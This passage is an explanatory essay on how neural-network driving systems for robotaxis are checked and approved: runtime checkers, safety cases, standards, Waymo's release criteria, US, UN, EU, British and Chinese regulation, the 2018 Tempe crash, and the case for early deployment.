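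Warnings may also come too late. At the 5% setting, the first version of the monitor gave an average of 2.3 seconds' warning before the highway crashes it detected. A car at 30 metres per second travels 69 metres in that time, but needs about 128 metres to stop if it responds after half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It may not need to stop completely, since the other vehicle is moving too. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a three-second horizon may not leave enough time to intervene. They measured only the warnings, so the study does not show how many crashes automatic braking would have prevented.

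### The dispute over purely end-to-end systems

In August 2026 Waymo argued that a company needs a separate checker to run driverless cars safely at scale. It cited the risk of black-box failures in pure end-to-end systems, which turn raw images directly into steering commands. Waymo calls the checker in its own system "non-negotiable". This checker, which the company describes as an independent validation layer, checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

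Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety requirements at the scale it operates. Even the best AI models hallucinate, he said, and a car cannot click "refresh" after a mistake. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because stricter safety standards would favour the company with the longest head start.

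Unlike the simple, verified component in Simplex, Waymo's layer is itself based on AI. This may help it handle situations that no formula covers, but engineers then have to test a second network they cannot fully explain. The layer also may not be fully independent. In December 2025 Waymo described a part of its large model that generates both the car's possible paths and "signals for trajectory validation". The software in the car mirrors that model's structure, so one mistake could affect both a path and the check on it.

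The layer also failed to stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses, and the violations continued into 2026. A checker can enforce a traffic law only if engineers have built in the right rule and the car recognises when it applies. Neither of Waymo's two accounts gives figures for how often the layer intervenes or how many dangerous paths it misses.

Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy argues for a single network in the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). He says that information is lost between separate modules, including how uncertain the perception is. A single network also takes a predictable time to respond, which matters in a moving car. He shows a Tesla crossing into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Engineers would struggle to specify how bad a puddle is compared with the risk of using that lane, but anyone looking at the scene can see that the lane is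 clear.

This is a good argument against writing all of driving as rules, but a weaker one against a checker, which can let the network decide what to do about the puddle and reject its path only if an oncoming car is too close. Banning all crossing of the centre line would be a bad rule.

No safety checker can make up for a network that lacks the skill to avoid danger early. In Elluswamy's best example, a car ahead spun out of control, and the Tesla braked at about 4 metres per second squared before that car hit the barrier and bounced back into the Tesla's lane. A checker that measured only current distances might not have detected a problem until the car bounced back.

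Wayve's Alex Kendall is more directly critical of hybrids. He told Sequoia Capital that attempts to combine rules with a learned system often "get the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. But he also said developers cannot simply add data and hope hallucinations go away. He wants an end-to-end system that is safe by design and can support a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. He therefore disagrees with Waymo mainly about how to build in the protection. In September 2026, Wayve and Uber launched the UK's first autonomous rides, in London, with human drivers still on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*).

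Crash records cannot settle the dispute because Waymo's cars also have more kinds of sensors than Tesla's and use detailed maps, and because Tesla does not publish the mileage needed for a comparison. Waymo could provide better evidence by running the same driving network through the same simulated scenes with the validation layer on and off, then publishing the crashes the layer prevented and the ones it caused.

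## What argument and what rules can turn test results into permission to drive?

Simulations, road miles, explanations and runtime checkers each provide some evidence about a company's driving network, but someone has to combine it and decide whether the car may drive without a human. Many developers do this with a safety case. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes a safety case as a formal way to explain how a company determines that its system is safe enough for public roads, together with the supporting evidence.

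### A small safety case

Suppose the taxi company wants to release version 12 of its network. Its safety case begins with the claim that version 12 is acceptably safe to carry passengers without a driver in one district, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 35 miles per hour. The engineers divide this into smaller claims that they can support separately, and write down why each one might be false.

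| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi stays within its permitted conditions | It stopped safely in all 400 trials with heavy rain or a closed boundary road | Rain may start in the middle of a turn |
| It handles known hazards at least as well as human drivers | Closed-loop simulation, with paired runs on the road | The engineers checked the simulator only in dry weather |
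| Unknown hazards are rare | Only 2% of recently recorded hazards were of a new type | A new type may be much more severe |
| Version 12 is no worse than version 11 | Results from 5,000 earlier left turns and a sealed test set | Both may lack the scene that triggers a regression |
| The runtime checker stops most dangerous plans | It rejected 99% of deliberately dangerous paths | It shares a perception system with the network |
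| The company can withdraw a bad version quickly | In a drill, engineers restored version 11 in 40 minutes | They knew in advance which fault to look for |

The company also has to argue that these six claims are enough to support the main one. A reviewer might point out that the list leaves out hackers, or passengers who open a door in front of a cyclist.

Even a complete list can make the main claim look more certain than it is. Suppose the engineers are 95% sure of each claim. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six claims are true is

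0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

If the doubts are related, the chance that all the claims are true could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. One false claim does not necessarily make the taxi dangerous, because the checker may stop a mistake that the regression tests missed. But the engineers cannot assume that the main claim is also 95% likely to be true.

They also need to say what "acceptably safe" means. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends separating global criteria, such as total injuries per mile, from criteria for particular scenarios. A car can meet one kind and fail the other. For example, Waymo's cars had an excellent injury record while they were illegally passing stopped school buses.

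None of the six claims requires knowing why the network turns left when it does. A company can therefore write a safety case for a black box, but it has to find other evidence for everything that a reviewer could check in ordinary software by reading the code.

### What the standards add

Four published standards help engineers decide what such a case should contain. An unexplained network causes a different difficulty with each.

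ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard, write requirements to control it, and trace every requirement through the design to a test. A network that misses a pedestrian may not have malfunctioned, since it computed exactly what its weights specify. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, by Koopman and the safety engineer Michael Wagner, also points out that the network has no design a human could understand and trace tests to.

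ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that cannot detect a cyclist against low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger these failures, reduce the danger and search again. Koopman and Wagner warn that if the hazards have a long tail of rare cases, a company may not be able to afford to find enough of them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the same concerns to AI components. Engineers who follow it set safety requirements for the network and its training data, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. They can require pictures of pedestrians of every height and in every kind of light, and still collect a dataset in which every pedestrian wears orange if no requirement covers clothing.

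UL 4600 requires a complete safety case for a vehicle that drives itself, but sets no pass mark for its driving. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show the company when an assumption in the safety case is wrong. A company can apply the standard to a network that nobody can explain, so the protection it provides depends on how well reviewers judge the safety case.

### How Waymo approves a release

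Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new version is ready. They fall roughly into three groups:

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| How the car drives | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; traffic rules; interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users; high-severity situations |
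| How engineers built and checked it | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| How the company handles problems | Conservative severity estimates for bugs; risk management; field safety |

To assess collision avoidance, Waymo tests the car in conflicts that other road users start and compares its performance with a reference model. One such model is an unimpaired human who is watching the danger, a higher standard than the average driver. To predict collision risk, the company combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of how they might have gone. It compares the predicted collision rate with a human benchmark and with earlier releases.

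The criterion on impeded progress covers cars that stop or get stranded in bad places, including near high-speed roads. For high-severity situations, Waymo considers how often it still discovers new ones, which serves much the same purpose as the Good–Turing estimate of unseen hazards.

Several criteria assess whether people did their work rather than how the car drove. For example, verification requires engineers to attach a measurable check to each requirement and assess the risk of every requirement that has not passed. Under the rule for bugs, engineers must investigate the root cause and assume the worst plausible severity. This rule is the closest thing to a demand for explanation. Finding the cause of one bug is much easier than explaining the whole network, but other causes can remain, as they did after the school-bus repair.

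At Waymo, each method has an owner who reports on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, and the Board approves them. This should make it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

The Board can approve a release with limits on weather, locations or total mileage. A mileage limit is useful when the company is unsure how safe the car is. If the taxi company can say only that its death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, a limit of 4 million miles keeps the expected number of deaths below

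12.5 × 4 / 100 = 0.5

The company can raise the limit as its evidence improves.

No criterion automatically takes priority over the others. Favarò and colleagues say that the Board normally weighs all the results together, but that a single event can block a deployment and has done so. They do not publish the targets, so an outsider cannot tell whether a version passed easily, barely passed or passed because the Board made an exception.

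According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies this analysis before it deploys safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces a new vehicle platform. The criteria, which include compliance with traffic rules, appeared about three months before the August 2025 release that led to the school-bus violations. If Waymo reviewed that release as it describes, the review either missed the behaviour or accepted it.

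### Releasing a car before its death rate is known

Even a very large test programme leaves the death rate uncertain. Koopman and Wagner imagine one with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded driving as input to the simulator, and 10 million miles of road testing to check it.

Suppose 50 types of hazard each occur once in 100 million miles. The recordings would probably miss about 18 of them, and the road tests about 45. A hazard of one of the 18 unrecorded types would occur about once every 5.4 million miles. If many of these hazards led to deaths, the car could be far more dangerous than human drivers even though it had passed every test.

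Koopman and Wagner propose a "positive trust balance". The company must have good evidence that the car will probably be safe enough, but it does not have to rule out every chance that the car will be unsafe. It makes up for the uncertainty with engineering rigour, close monitoring after release and a strong safety culture. Koopman and Wagner consider all of these necessary, along with as much testing as is feasible.

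Engineering rigour includes applying ISO 26262 to the conventional software and keeping validation data out of training. Monitoring means investigating near misses as well as crashes. If the taxi is as dangerous as human drivers and has 500 near misses for every death, a version that drives 24 million miles will have about 0.24 deaths but 120 near misses. A version twice as dangerous would have about 240 near misses, a difference engineers could not overlook. However, near misses have the same weakness as other surrogates for deaths.

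Koopman and Wagner write that a company cannot justify a low standard at release by saying it expects to fix the bugs later, or justify neglecting established safety practice by saying the practices for machine learning are still immature. They also write that no developer should release a car it suspects is unacceptably dangerous and then wait for several fatal crashes before acting.

This is a reasonable way to decide when the decision can't wait for complete evidence. Its weak point is safety culture, since outsiders find it hard to measure and a company under pressure to launch may overrate its own. Monitoring adds little safety if the company responds slowly to near misses.

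### A persuasive case for an unsafe car

A company that wants to launch has an incentive to collect favourable evidence. This danger predates driverless cars. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job" in his official review of 2009. He found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

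A safety case is worth something only if an unsafe car would probably have failed to get one. Suppose 80% of the networks that companies want to release are safe, and that every safe network gets a convincing case. If a skilled team can also write a convincing case for 90% of the unsafe ones, then the chance that a network with a convincing case is safe is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.82

The case has raised confidence by only two percentage points. If tough reviewers let through only 20% of the cases for unsafe networks, confidence rises to about 95%.

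Independent review can help a great deal, but only if the reviewers look for reasons to reject the safety case. At Waymo, certified safety experts write the safety case, separately from the people who developed and run the methods it describes. Another independent reviewer then checks it for bias. Favarò and colleagues describe that reviewer as internal to the company, so these arrangements protect better against honest overconfidence than against commercial pressure.

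The taxi company could test its reviewers using the version that pulled out too early in four of 5,000 left turns, which it still has. One team would prepare the best possible case for that version and give it to reviewers who do not know about the fault. If they approve it, their approval of version 12 is weak evidence that version 12 is safe. One trial would not be enough to estimate how often reviewers approve a faulty version, but even one wrong approval would be worth knowing about.

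### American self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. Those standards mainly concern equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights. They do not require a company to show that its driving network can turn left safely, to explain the network's decisions, or to submit a safety case.

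Tesla's Cybercab shows how the system works. Tesla certified that the car met all applicable standards, although it has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in it in Austin, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 cars.

On September 10 the agency followed up with a special order of 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reports that failing to answer fully and truthfully could cost Tesla up to $139 million. He expects Tesla to argue that some standards do not apply to a car with no driver. One of the standards at issue requires a driver to operate the service brakes with a foot control.

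Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. It replied, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. The public therefore cannot see why Tesla believes the car is legal.

Zoox's taxi also has no steering wheel, but Zoox petitioned NHTSA first and won approval in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. NHTSA has begun work on eight changes to its standards, covering items such as brake pedals, windscreen wipers and rearview mirrors. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) notes that the existing standards remain in force until that work is finished.

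Even if Tesla wins this dispute completely, it will have shown only that a car can legally lack a brake pedal, not that the network brakes when it should. Federal regulators usually examine driving behaviour only after something has gone wrong on the road. On October 9, for example, NHTSA began evaluating a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

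A US company can install a retrained network across its fleet without asking NHTSA. The company must report certain crashes. If it or the agency finds a safety defect, the company must recall the cars, often by installing another update.

States can demand more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves the operational design domain in which a driverless service may run. A Waymo filing shows that the department approved an amended domain for the company in November 2025. Retraining the network for the same streets differs from expanding the service area, but it may alter the risk just as much.

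### United Nations and European rules

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global rules for cars that drive themselves. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor the cars after release. They must also use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the car drives at least as well as a competent human.

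The rules come in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force but, according to a United Nations notice (2026), will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of July 30, 2026. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027. The other form, a global technical regulation, also covers countries such as the United States and China, but each country has to write it into its own law.

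Neither form depends mainly on a driving test with a pass mark. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes the approach as based on the safety case. According to a negotiation record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods.

The rules are also technology neutral, as an expert quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) points out. A manufacturer can therefore use an end-to-end network if it can support its case. A proposal that negotiators received in November 2026 would add more oversight of training data, model development and changes to the model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it too would work through company processes rather than technical requirements for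 the network.

Another UN document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained network as a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again, followed by a controlled software update. The taxi company would have to do this every six weeks. How much protection this process gives depends on whether the assessors examine the new network or mostly confirm that the company followed its usual procedure.

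*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires tests, an assessment of the manufacturer's safety management, and reports on how the cars perform in use. It also requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk, because the European Commission considered tests alone inadequate for such a complex system. The manufacturer must outline the software's architecture, but a block diagram is enough, so it could meet this requirement for an end-to-end network without explaining any of the network's decisions.

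The EU defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) points out that this baseline doesn't make clear how a company should handle matters that accident totals do not capture. Regulators could read the definition strictly enough to keep a car that passes stopped school buses off the road, but a company could argue that the car's overall risk was still low.

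Manufacturers must identify the software version that the approval covers, and general EU law requires them to notify the authority of relevant changes. The authority then decides whether it can extend the existing approval or needs new tests.

The EU also limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible, but only for automated parking at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. For driverless taxis, the limit reduces the harm from early mistakes but also slows the collection of evidence. If 1,500 taxis each drove 40,000 miles in a year without a death, their 60 million miles would show only that the death rate was below 5 per 100 million miles.

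### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver. Each authorised vehicle will have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives, and regulators will be able to suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

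The Act also makes it a crime for that company to withhold information relevant to safety or to give false information about it. This addresses the problem of the persuasive safety case more directly than another test would, because it gives managers a personal reason to disclose bad results. But it does little about faults that people overlook in good faith.

Much of the system, including how authorities will treat updates, still depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and brought forward permits for small passenger pilots to 2026.

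China has tightened control over software updates after a fatal crash. In March 2025, three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 whose driver-assistance system had been on seconds before the crash. The following month, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop testing unfinished driver-assistance features on customers. It also told them to test updates thoroughly, release them less often and get the necessary approval before sending them to cars. Updates that change automated driving at Level 3 or above need the ministry's permission.

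These rules restrict the improvement loop. A company cannot test an uncertain repair by releasing it to thousands of private owners. The rules may also delay good repairs, so the ministry needs a fast procedure for urgent faults.

China is also preparing a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. In June 2026, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported that the draft was complete and going through approval. The standard will add standardised test scenarios to the UN approach. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), it will also strengthen user training to prevent misuse.

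| Rules | Explanation of the network | Driving tests before release | Evidence about company processes | What a retrained network triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | No | No | No | No approval; a recall if a safety defect emerges |
| UN Regulation No. 185, not yet in force | No | Yes | Yes | New validation and assessment |
| EU | Only an outline of the design | Yes | Yes | Notice of relevant changes; possibly new tests |
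| Britain, not fully in force | Not in the Act itself | Left to detailed regulations | Left to detailed regulations | Left to detailed regulations |
| China | No general requirement | Yes | Yes | Ministry approval at Level 3 or above |

### The death in Tempe

A company usually has to test on public roads before it can satisfy any of these rules. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's November 2019 report describes how several safeguards failed.

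The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, because false alarms could cause dangerous braking. The company also kept Volvo's emergency braking off whenever Uber's computer was driving. It relied on the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

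The car's several layers of protection depended on one another. Uber had disabled or delayed the automatic braking on the assumption that the driver would be watching, and the driver was supervising a car that usually needed no help. The company could not effectively check whether its drivers stayed alert. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and inadequate safety culture had contributed.

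Engineers could have read the code that discarded Herzberg's earlier movements, and the one-second delay was a deliberate choice, so neither involved a black box. A law requiring an explainable car would not have saved her unless someone had also examined the explanation and had the authority to stop the tests. The NTSB criticised Arizona for not requiring Uber to have a safety plan approved before testing.

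Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had failed at an important job, but she had not designed the system that depended so heavily on it.

### Risks that other people did not choose

Passengers in a driverless taxi can choose another way to travel, but Herzberg had no choice about sharing the road with a test car. A company cannot ask every pedestrian for consent, and a notice on its website is not consent. A public authority can decide on pedestrians' behalf, but it needs the power to refuse and enough information to do so. This is one reason Tesla's confidential answers matter to people who will never ride in a Cybercab.

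A fall in total deaths can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 80 deaths among people in cars and 20 among pedestrians, while driverless cars covering the same distance cause 30 and 40. Total deaths fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrian deaths double. The EU's definition refers to the overall risk to occupants and other road users, so a company could argue that these cars were acceptable under it.

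Koopman and Wagner suggest checking whether a car puts vulnerable road users at increased risk, and Waymo has a separate criterion for its cars' interactions with them. A fair rule could require that self-driving cars put no such group at greater risk than human drivers do. Risk is harder to measure for smaller groups, and a company may need many years of driving to learn how safe its cars are for people in wheelchairs. It could stage those encounters on a closed course first, so that it does not have to learn from collisions with wheelchair users.

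### Does waiting cost lives?

Human drivers also impose risks that nobody agreed to. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios they modelled, because the cars replaced human drivers sooner and continued to improve. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

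The argument is sound if the cars really are 10% safer. Koopman and Wagner point out that Kalra and Groves assumed everyone knew exactly how safe the cars were at release. In practice, a company would need many billions of miles of driving to show an improvement that small.

The missing uncertainty can change the answer. Suppose human drivers have one death per 100 million miles, and driverless cars would replace 50 billion miles of human driving over five years. Human drivers would cause 500 deaths over that distance. If the cars are 10% safer, releasing them saves 50 lives. If they are actually 50% more dangerous, it costs 250. With p as the chance that the cars are safer, early release saves lives on average only if

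50p > 250(1 − p)

so p has to be above 83%.

Monitoring can lower that figure considerably. Suppose a regulator would detect the more dangerous car after 5 billion miles and take it off the road. By then it would have caused about 75 deaths, compared with about 45 for the safer car, and that difference is usually large enough to tell them apart. Releasing the more dangerous car would then cause 25 extra deaths instead of 250, and early release would save lives on average if p is above 33%. This is the best argument for a positive trust balance. It works only if the company stops when the evidence suggests the car is the more dangerous one, and if retraining does not keep resetting the count.

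Some supporters of early release go further and argue that even a car more dangerous than human drivers might eventually save lives if releasing it makes it improve faster. This argument requires the driverless miles themselves to produce the improvement. Supervised driving, shadow mode and simulation can provide many of the same lessons at lower risk, and when the remaining hazards are numerous but individually rare, each new lesson can be less valuable than the last. The people killed in the early years would also not be the ones who benefit later.

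Waymo's record on city streets now supports Kalra and Groves's premise much better than the evidence did in 2017, at least for injuries, but it does not support that premise for a new company's car or for Waymo's cars on freeways.
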